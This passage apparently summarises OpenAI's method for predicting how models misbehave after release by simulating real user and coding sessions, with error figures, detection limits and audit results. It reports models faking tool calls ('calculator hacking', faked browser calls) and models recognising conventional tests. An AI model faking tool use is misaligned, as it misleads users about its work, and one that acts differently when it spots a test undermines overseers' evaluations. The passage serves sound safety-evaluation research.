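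The method is least accurate when models use tools. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which it underestimated by a factor of 21. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what users asked. For example, a repeated web search can return different pages, and files may have changed. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

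OpenAI is trying to close this gap by having another language model simulate the tools' responses. It simulated 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, giving the model each original session, the code repository, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some live systems. A second model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulation initially fooled it 11.6% of the time and eventually 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions.

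OpenAI estimates that the simulation can detect only behaviour that occurs in at least about one in 200,000 messages. This limit matters for shortcuts involving tools that users seldom need. If one message in 100 leads to a browser call and the model fakes one call in 5,000, the shortcut appears in only one message in 500,000, and the simulation would probably miss it.

A simulation can also reveal behaviour that nobody was tracking, if an automated audit searches the new replies for it. OpenAI says this would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations, so the evidence for the audit is a single case, assessed in hindsight. The realistic setting does seem to make the test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations,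 while it almost always recognised conventional tests.

OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations two to three years older than current ones. Its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private conversations. Outside auditors could therefore make rough predictions without a company's private records, if the company gave them access to the model before release.
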